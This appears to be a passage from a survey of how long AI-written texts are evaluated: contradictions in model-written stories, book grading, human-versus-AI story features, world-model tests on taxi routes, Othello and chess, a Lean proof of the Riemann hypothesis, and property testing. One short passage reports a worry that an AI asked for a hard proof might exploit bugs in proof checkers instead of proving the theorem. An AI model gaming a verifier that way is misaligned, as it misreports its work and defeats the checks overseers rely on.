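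Ahuja and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes in text that other models had written, with a second model call to verify its findings. It found a plot hole in 31% of the original fairy tales and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them. No other model's summaries had a lower rate. The grader's advantage on GPT-4o is therefore 14 points, although many of its findings in the originals are probably false alarms. In one summary, a dragon falls asleep for a year and then chases the prince, with no mention of the brothers who woke it.

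### Contradictions in stories that models write

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models contradict themselves in long stories. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The checker, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, collects passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and has to quote both sides of each contradiction.

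By this measure, GPT-5 made 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.52. The weakest models made more than three. Most errors were in the timeline or in factual details such as a character's appearance. The two sides of a contradiction about dates or places were typically about 30% of the story apart, or 2,700 words in a story of 9,000, so a grader that reads one page at a time would see only one side. For unintended changes of narrator, the gap was only about 5%.

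Li and colleagues also found that two small Qwen models were less certain of their next token where they contradicted themselves. Average entropy in the contradictory passages was 12% higher than in the whole text for one model and 19% higher for the other. Local entropy is therefore a warning sign that takes little compute to check, although a model can also be uncertain because many good continuations exist.

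The error counts are probably too low, because the checker found only 55% of the 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories. Of the errors it reported, 88% were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 17% of the planted errors, but they received a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their result reflects hurried reading more than what a careful editor could do.

The undercount gets worse for longer stories. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the benchmark to 100,000 words and used the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. When it read a whole story at once, it reported roughly 40% fewer errors per 10,000 words at 50,000 words than at 20,000, and the rate fell another 40% or so at 100,000. They think this happened because the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text.

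They solve this by placing a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge reads everything but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting statements comes after the marker. This gives it the same access as Cao and Vempala's distinguishers, a full prefix and a bounded window, except that the model also wrote the prefix. The test can therefore detect errors that have built up over the whole book, but it misses contradictions that occur entirely before the marker.

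Wan and Chen compared two ways of writing a long story chapter by chapter. In the first, the model rewrites a summary after each chapter and sees only that summary and the outline when it writes the next chapter. In the second, it keeps a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved promises to the reader, and can look up earlier chapters. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words in the final window.

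| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

At 10,000 words, the window covers the whole story and the first chapters have little earlier text to contradict, which may explain part of the increase between 10,000 and 20,000 words. The numbers are far higher than those for GPT-5 on ConStory-Bench. A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse, so the difference must come largely from the judge and from how the errors are counted, and comparisons are only meaningful under the same judge.

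The same judge also rated the quality of the writing from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.6 Luna with summaries, this rating fell only from 9.2 at 10,000 words to 9.1 at 100,000, while contradictions rose by 41%. An evaluator who saw only the quality rating would have missed the increase in contradictions.

### Chapters, summaries or the whole book

Grading a novel for general quality raises the same choice between parts and whole. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 new novels with an average length of 121,000 tokens and compared automatic grades for 150 of them with the average ratings of readers on the website Goodreads. They tried four methods:

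- **Whole book:** the model reads everything and gives one grade. They tested this only on books short enough for the models.
- **Chapter average:** the model grades each chapter, with a summary of the earlier ones for context, and a program averages the grades.
- **Running update:** the model revises its review and grade after every chapter.
- **Summary:** the model grades a summary of the plot and characters, together with a few excerpts that show the style.

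They measured agreement by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the grader and readers rank all books the same way and 0 for a random ranking. If there are no ties, it can be converted into the share of book pairs that the grader and readers put in the same order.

| GPT-4o's method | Correlation with readers | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 0.055 | 53% |
| Running update | 0.109 | 55% |
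| Summary | 0.134 | 57% |
| Chapter average | 0.152 | 58% |

With 150 books, a random ranking would typically have a correlation about 0.055 away from zero, so GPT-4o's grades for whole books were no better than guesses. The difference between summaries and chapter averages is also too small to mean much. A small model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reader reviews reached a correlation of 0.277 from summaries, which means it ordered 64% of pairs correctly. Training on reader reviews helped more than any change in how the grader read the book.

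The methods that split the book each have a weakness that better models won't remove. In a 40-chapter novel, a last chapter that deserves a 1 instead of a 4 lowers the chapter average by only 0.075, although it may ruin the book. A summary can leave out a fault or create one, as with the sleeping dragon. Running updates carry early misjudgements forward.

Reader ratings are also a poor standard for coherence, because people rate a book by how much they enjoyed it and many will forgive a plot hole. All the graders in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may well assess whole books better, although Wan and Chen's judge still missed many contradictions in 2026.

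### StoryScope

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for any differences in how people and language models construct stories, not just faults such as plot holes and contradictions. They tried to leave writing style out of the comparison.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash read 10,272 published short stories and wrote a prompt for each, with its main characters, setting and theme.
2. Five models wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Together with the originals, this gave 61,608 stories with an average length of 4,753 words.
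3. GPT-5.1 outlined 600 stories in a fixed template, compared those that shared a prompt, and proposed multiple-choice questions about the differences. After merging duplicates, 304 questions remained.
4. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story. On a sample of 240 answers, it agreed well with two human readers.
5. Russell and colleagues removed 47 questions that depended on style and trained a classifier on the answers to the other 257.

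The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% on unseen prompts. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for human and AI stories, so a classifier that labeled every story "AI" would score poorly, even though it would be right for five stories in six. The result was the same when the human and AI stories had matching lengths.

Thirty of the features were especially reliable at separating human stories from those of all five models, and a classifier using only these features reached 84.8%. Eleven of the thirty concern how often stories make a certain choice. Three of the eleven appear twice in the table because one answer is more common in human stories and another in AI stories.

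| Choice | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion mainly shown through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion mainly named outright | 29% | 8% |
| Smells prominent | 57% | 82% |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue used for philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| Protagonist's choice decides the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Ending turns on inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| Main character introduced by outward description | 30% | 52% |
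| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Subplots that echo the theme | 42% | 21% |
| Only vague echoes of other works | 50% | 72% |
| Balance of open and vague references | 37% | 16% |
| Other works referred to by name | 47% | 24% |
| Protagonist morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

The other 19 are ratings. AI stories scored higher on explicit morals, the weight of moral questions, unity of theme, and an unbroken chain of causes. They also had more sensory detail, more nature, more precise descriptions of space, a clearer setting at the start, more settings that mirror a character's mood, more access to characters' thoughts, and a longer build-up before the first danger. Human stories had more jumps in time, flashbacks, broken chronology to delay a revelation, and surprises that change the meaning of earlier scenes. They also had more locations, dialogue, direct address to the reader, and breaks of the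 fourth wall.

A single feature is weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote a given story, since more than half of the human narrators also comment on the theme. Emotion shown through the body has an advantage of 0.43 when used alone as a distinguisher, and most of the other features in the table have advantages between 0.2 and 0.26. The classifier does well because it combines many such differences.

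Fluent stories can therefore differ measurably in their overall construction. But a passage is enough to tell the sources apart. ModernBERT, a text classifier given at most 512 tokens of each story, reached 99.9%. Wording is a more reliable sign of model authorship than plot, but it is easier to change. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini edit clichés and overwrought phrases out of 278 of its own stories, the macro-F1 of the narrative classifier fell by only 1.6 points.

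Some of the supposedly structural features, such as smells and bodily emotion, are visible in a single paragraph. Features that require reading more of the story were weaker on their own. A classifier using only the questions about chronology reached 62.0%, and one using only the questions about plot reached 74.5%, compared with 80.2% for the questions about characters.

The experiment didn't measure quality, so it can't show which way of building a story is better. A reader may want a story with one plot line and a clear moral. Some of the differences may also come from the set-up. The prompts described each story's theme and mood, which could encourage a model to spell them out, while the human authors had no such instructions. The human originals also include work by Poe, Dickens and Conan Doyle, and older fiction addresses the reader more freely.

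Human stories were also more varied. Russell and colleagues measured how far each story's combination of features was from its nearest neighbours. Of the human stories, 24.7% were among the most unusual tenth of all stories, compared with 7.1% of the AI stories. Readers of a thousand AI stories might well find them too similar, but a grader that scores one story at a time can't detect this, even if it reads every word.

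## Testing whether a model tracks the situation behind its text

A plot hole such as a dead king sitting on his throne can arise when a model loses track of the situation it is describing. The error may take a long time to appear, because a story in which the king has secretly died and one in which he has fled abroad can continue in the same words for fifty pages. A test on the next few sentences can't show which situation the model is tracking, or whether it is tracking either.

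Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed tests of whether a model tracks the situation behind its text. They used street routes, a board game and logic puzzles because, in each, exact rules determine the situation after every token.

### States and continuations

A finite automaton has a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each token. For a taxi ride, the state could be the taxi's current intersection, and the tokens could be directions such as "north". If no street leads north from there, "north" puts the automaton into a reject state, which it never leaves. A text is valid if it avoids the reject state. A state can carry information over any distance, while a rule that only checks short windows cannot. For example, an automaton needs just two states to track whether the number of 1s so far in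 a long string of bits is even or odd.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, gives a condition for two texts to lead to the same state. Two beginnings belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe the valid texts exactly when there are finitely many groups, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group. Any two of its states therefore differ in at least one continuation, which is valid from one state and invalid from the other, but that continuation may be long.

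### A Connect-4 player that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, and a move is legal if the column still has room. The game goes on until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so the state is just the number of disks in each column.

Suppose each move in a game drops one disk into a column, and each column can hold 1,000 disks. On one board, column 1 has 990 disks and column 2 has 995. On another, column 1 has 995 and column 2 has 990. The other columns are nearly empty on both boards. Six more disks fit into column 1 on the first board but not on the second. Any sequence of five or fewer moves is legal on both boards, so testing whether a model's next five moves are legal can't show whether it distinguishes the two boards.

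Suppose a model gives each column a probability of 1/7 regardless of earlier moves. If we choose the height of each column at random from 0 to 1,000, the chance that no column is full, and so every move is legal, is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. The model would look nearly perfect on a test of single moves, although it has no information about the board. Its chance of playing all 7,000 moves of a game legally is about one in 100 billion.

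### Exact and nearly exact next tokens

Vafa and colleagues define a model as having recovered the rules if, after every valid beginning, it can generate exactly the valid continuations. They prove that this is equivalent to the model always giving nonzero probability to exactly the next tokens that the rules allow. A continuation is valid if the rules allow each of its tokens in turn, and the model can generate it if each token in turn has nonzero probability. If the allowed tokens and the tokens with nonzero probability are the same at every step, then the valid continuations are the same as those the model can generate.

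A model that is right at 99.9% of positions has no such guarantee, because its errors may all fall where the states differ. In the even-parity example with 1,000 bits, the model allows exactly the right tokens at 999 positions, but half of its strings are invalid.

The definition ignores how often the model writes each valid text. A model can also fail it despite matching the training distribution perfectly. For example, a model that perfectly imitated strong chess players would never make certain silly but legal moves, so by this definition it would not have recovered the rules of chess.

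### The compression and distinction tests

The compression test checks whether a model treats two routes the same way when they lead to the same state. For taxi rides, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

1. Choose a state at random, and draw two different random routes of the same length that lead to it.
2. Have the model write 30 continuations after the first route, using only tokens to which it gives a probability above 1%.
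3. Calculate the probability of every token in those continuations after the second route.
4. If any of them is 1% or lower, the model fails on this pair. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

The distinction test uses two different states.

1. Draw a route to each state.
2. List the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. Vafa and colleagues looked at continuations of up to five turns.
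3. Count how many of these the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. This share is the recall.
4. Sample continuations that the model accepts after the first route but not after the second, and count how many of them the true rules also separate. This share is the precision.

In symbols, let D be the set of continuations that are valid from the first state only, and B the shortest of them, meaning those that stay valid from both states until the last token. Let D_m and B_m be the same sets according to the model. Then

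$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap D_m|}{|B|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D|}{|B_m|}.$$

In the compression test, D is empty because the states are the same, so the precision for a pair is 1 if B_m is also empty and 0 otherwise.

A Connect-4 player that ignores the board accepts every continuation from every position. It scores 1 for compression and 0 for distinction recall, so an evaluator needs both tests.

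Both tests have more access than Cao and Vempala's next-k-token distinguishers because they compare a model's behaviour after two prefixes. The prefixes are also random legal routes, which may look nothing like the training text, so a guarantee based on low training loss does not cover them.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan from early 2014 and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned routes into sequences of tokens: the origin, the destination, up to about 100 compass directions, and a token for the end. They then trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of routes:

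- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, for a model with 89 million parameters.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes with random turns, also for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

On ordinary tests, 96% to 99% of the three models' routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. The table also includes a probe, a simple function that Vafa and colleagues trained to read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity.

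| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by the probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model could tell different states apart but often treated the same state as two different ones. Its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after each route, but fell to 50% when they compared full continuations.

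Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map that each model's routes implied. A program started from the real intersections and traced 6,400 generated routes, adding a false street only when no real one fit the route. The map for the random-walk model still included streets labelled "northwest" that run east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To test whether occasional random errors could explain this, they inserted such errors into correct routes at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random slips.

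### Forced detours

Vafa and colleagues simulated detours around closed streets by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a possible way to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that stayed valid.

| Chance of a forced turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
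| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the forced turn was the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the shortest-path model fell to 66% with turns forced at a rate of 1%, and the random-walk model fell to 51% at a rate of 75%.

The shortest paths average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of being forced, only about a third of the routes contain a forced turn. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that one forced turn was usually enough to ruin a route. A test that let the model write its own routes would have missed the problem almost completely.

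The comparison is somewhat unfair because the shortest-path model's training data contained no detours. A model could imitate shortest paths perfectly and still handle detours badly. But anyone who wants to use the model for navigation needs to know that it fails when a street is closed.

### Othello and seating puzzles

A transformer can pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests of legal moves and on internal probes.

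| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random forced moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

As with the taxi routes, the model trained on more varied sequences learned more of the rules. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games give little evidence about which moves are legal.

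To test general language models, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. In the compression test, the model read two lists of statements that left the same arrangements possible. After each list, it had to decide whether a further statement could be true.

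| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but usually contradicted itself somewhere when they left several arrangements open.

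### All-or-nothing scoring and the probability threshold

A moderate number of errors can produce a low compression score, because a single disagreement fails a pair. In the seating test, the model judged up to five further statements after each list. If it made independent mistakes on 16% of its judgements, it would agree with itself on all five only about 21% of the time, which is GPT-4's score. In the taxi test, 30 continuations of 85 turns contain 2,550 turns, and a pair passes only if all of them clear the threshold. If one turn in a thousand fell short at random, only 8% of pairs would pass.

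The results also depend on where the tester sets the threshold. A trained model gives every token some probability, so the tester has to decide how small a probability counts as a rejection. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests at other thresholds, with these results for the random-walk model:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
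| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The paper concludes that the model's picture of the map is incoherent at every threshold. But the score in the third row is much better than the headline score of 0.50, and a reader who saw only that row might have called the model imperfect rather than incoherent. The two shortest-path models scored poorly on distinction at all four thresholds.

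### A good map and a lost position

Part of the failure came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer reached a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of its routes stayed valid with a 75% chance of a random forced turn. Training a network to also predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. This second network's reconstructed map had few false streets, and most of them were local.

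The two measures don't always improve together. Teoh and colleagues also tried a third method, which predicts several tokens jointly. Its compression score was only 0.32, but it scored 87% on detours, slightly better than the ordinary transformer.

A more direct reply came from Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, who examined the inside of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model. They found an accurate map there:

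- They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.
- The internal pattern for an intersection also encoded its exact set of legal turns in 99.4% of cases.
- From the network's state during a ride, they could predict which intersection a given turn would lead to 89% of the time.
- The model used this information. When they replaced the pattern for the current intersection with that of another one next to the destination, the model usually chose the turn that was right from the new place.

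According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it loses track of its position. The network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the map reconstruction test, where they produced 57% of the failures. Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

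The low compression score came from errors during long continuations, not from a failure to recognise that two routes ended in the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the network placed the taxi at the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the two routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 0.983 for destinations one to four turns away and 0.167 for those more than 60 turns away. Strengthening the signal for the true position throughout the test raised the score from 0.524 to 0.691.

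The tests correctly detected that the model was unreliable, since a passenger would end up on a nonexistent street in either case, but they were less good at showing why. An engineer who believed that the map was wrong might start again, while one who knew about the lost position could add training routes with distant destinations. The original diagnosis is much better supported for the two models trained on shortest paths, from which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of the intersections.

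Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, found a similar gap after training Gemma 2 9B to solve planning problems such as stacking blocks. For some versions of the model, the output probabilities could not be used to tell valid actions from invalid ones, but a probe of the model's internal activity could tell them apart.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model by what is inside the network, so even a perfect score on a behavioural test would not prove that a network has one. They point out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game. This matters less to an evaluator who only needs valid text, although a system that memorises cases may fail on new ones.

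### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Another criticism is that requiring a model to recover the rules completely is too strict. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can always learn the exact rules from valid examples alone, even when a finite automaton describes them. They therefore test only for soundness, which requires the model's chosen next token to be legal after every valid beginning but allows the model to leave out legal moves. This test needs no probability threshold and also applies to rules too complex for a finite automaton.

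They trained 24 chess models and had each play black in 1,000 games against opponents that always moved legally. The strongest opponent chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. For the model trained on ten million random games by ordinary next-token prediction, the share of games with an illegal move depended heavily on the opponent:

| Opponent's moves | Games with an illegal move by the model |
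|---|---|
| The model's own favourites | 17% |
| The model's least likely legal moves | 52% |
| Random | 67% |
| Chosen to provoke an illegal reply | 97% |

More than 99.7% of this model's moves in ordinary test games were legal. The second row is for the adversarial detour of Vafa and colleagues. It was a weaker test than random play here, so passing it is limited evidence that a model knows the rules.

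A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable. Against the strongest opponent, it made an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with openings from its training data, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity think the model had seemed reliable because play kept returning to familiar positions. Many of their models also became unreliable after move 150, the maximum length of the training games, although the rules of chess do not change there.

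### Results for newer language models

The language models in the seating experiment are from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published compression and distinction scores for the leading models of 2026. Related tests have had mixed results.

Language models have clearly improved at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly made tasks and used a program to check every step of their plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning software solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary symbols lowered the scores, but Gemini remained competitive. In this test, as in a taxi ride without detours, the model chooses its own route, so it can stay with sequences it handles well.

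Models do worse when someone else chooses the events. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), a model reads the starting state of a simple world and a list of events, then has to give the complete final state. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. If it had made independent errors on 5% of the events, it would have been right about 4% of the time after 64. All six models sometimes gave the right state for a long list of events but the wrong state for a shorter part of the same list. Since they answered each question separately, this pattern suggests slips in following the events more than a fixed misunderstanding of the rules.

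Such a task can be hard even with few states if there are many possible actions. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) had models carry out the steps of made-up automata. With 40 states and 2 possible actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash could complete 50 steps without a mistake. With 2 states and 40 actions, only about half of its runs were still correct after 50 steps.

### Situations without known rules

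All these tests require the evaluator to know the true rules. Vafa explains in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that the team chose its problems because their rules are known. For a novel or a report on a town's finances, nobody can list the states or all the valid continuations.

A language model could write the rules down, but different models may write different ones. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compared model-written descriptions of games with reference versions. Of the 134 descriptions that passed basic validity checks, 28 matched the reference structure exactly, and the most common error was adding structure that the reference lacked. Some of the differences probably arose because a situation can have several reasonable descriptions, and then there is no single automaton to test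 against.

The compression test may be easier to adapt than the distinction test, because it needs only two texts that describe events ending in the same situation. An evaluator could write two accounts of a council meeting that differ in wording and order but end with the same members, votes and budget, then ask a model the same questions after each. Different answers would reveal an error even without an answer key. Identical answers would be weaker evidence that the model tracks the situation, since a model that ignored both accounts would also give them.

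## When many local checks do verify the whole

Formal proofs, unlike novels and reports, follow exact rules that fit on a few pages and determine whether each line is allowed where it appears. A computer can therefore verify a proof of millions of lines while looking at only a few of them at a time.

### A proof in four lines

A formal proof is a list of statements in a language with exact rules. Here P stands for "the motion passed" and Q for "the ferry will close".

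| Line | Statement | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | The motion passed | Premise |
| 2 | P → Q | If the motion passed, the ferry will close | Premise |
| 3 | Q | The ferry will close | From 1 and 2 |
| 4 | P ∧ Q | The motion passed and the ferry will close | From 1 and 3 |

Checking one line at a time verifies the conclusion under three conditions:

- Every line is a premise or names the few earlier lines it follows from.
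- The rules preserve truth, so they never lead from true lines to a false one.
- The checker checks every line.

To see why, suppose the premises are true but line 4 is false. Then some line is the first false one. It isn't a premise, so the proof must claim to derive it from earlier lines, which are all true. No rule that preserves truth can derive a false line from true ones, so the check of that line fails. The argument works for a proof of any length.

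Each of these checks reads only a few lines, but those lines can be any distance apart. Line 10,000 of a longer proof might depend on line 1, and a ten-line window sliding down the page would never contain both at once. A grader that looks up the lines a step cites needs to read only those lines and the step itself.

Writing down intermediate results can make other texts checkable in this way. In the example of the ferry that crossed a river on some days of the month, a grader that missed one day could not detect the contradiction. But if the report also states which bank the ferry ended each day on, the grader can check each day's sentence against the previous evening's bank. At least one of these 30 comparisons fails if the account of the month is inconsistent.

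### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Mathematicians use this function to study the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

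A Lean proof consists of declarations, each a definition or a theorem with its proof. A small program called the kernel checks each declaration against the earlier ones it uses. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains a log of these checks. The exported proof has 1,468,418 declarations, and its only premises are Lean's three standard axioms.

A checker needs an extremely low error rate at this scale. If it had an independent one-in-a-million chance of misjudging each declaration, it would have a 77% chance of misjudging at least one of these. Language models that grade text are far less reliable than that. The kernel can be that reliable because it applies fixed rules and gives the same answer every time, but a bug in it could let a false proof through.

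Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to.

The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. In Sutherland's log for the Riemann proof, a checker called nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, while Breitner's checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Con-leche also has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

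None of this requires anyone to understand the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof first and hope mathematicians will now explain its ideas.

### Checking that the statement is the right one

If every line passes, the last line follows from the axioms, but someone still has to decide whether it means what mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless author might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which there include 0. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

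This mistake is fairly harmless, since no proof of the false statement would pass. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. Suppose someone stated the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros with real part above 1. There are no such zeros, so the statement would be true and easy to prove, and every line of the proof could pass.

In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

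The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the proof. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two files contain everything the proof claims, and the other 175,185 only support them. A person therefore has to check only a short statement and the definitions behind it, rather than 17 million lines.

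Those definitions can be long. Xena mentions a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them AI-generated, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Sometimes the Lean code proves something other than the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily conclude that it verified the main theorem.

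### What a sample of checks can establish

Property testing is the theory of what we can learn about a long text from a sample of it. A string of n symbols is ε-far from a property if more than εn symbols must change for the string to have the property. A tester must accept strings that have the property and reject strings that are ε-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. It may accept or reject the strings in between.

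For example, suppose a string of n bits must never contain two 1s in a row. If the string is ε-far from this rule, repairing it requires changing more than εn bits. Changing one bit in each separate "11" pair is enough to repair it, so there must be more than εn such pairs. A randomly chosen pair of neighbours is therefore "11" with probability at least ε. With ε = 0.01, checking about 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding a violation, however long the string is.

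Alon, Krivelevich and colleagues, in *Regular Languages are Testable with a Constant Number of Queries*, prove a similar result for every regular language, that is, every set of strings a finite automaton can recognise. Their tester never rejects a valid string. The number of bits it reads is on the order of 1/ε times a power of log(1/ε), and does not grow with n. The main case of the proof concerns automata that can get from any live state to any other.

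1. Go through the string and cut off a piece as soon as no valid string could contain that piece at that position. Call these pieces impossible.
2. Flip the last bit of each impossible piece, which makes it possible again.
3. Join the pieces into a valid string. Each join requires changing at most m bits, where m depends only on the automaton.
4. With h impossible pieces, the repair takes roughly hm changes. If the string needs at least εn changes, h must therefore be at least about εn/m.
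5. So many separate pieces can't all be long, so random short stretches of the string are likely to contain one.

The theorem also covers the even-parity rule, but it has no practical value there. Changing one bit makes any odd string even, so no long string is ε-far from satisfying the rule, and a tester can meet the definition by accepting every long string without reading it. Property testing can detect texts with many faults, but it can't rule out a single fault.

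The number of reads needed also depends on what counts as one change. In *Property Testing of Regular Languages*, Bathie and Starikovskaya allow insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, and show that testing then takes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) reads.

### Nested brackets

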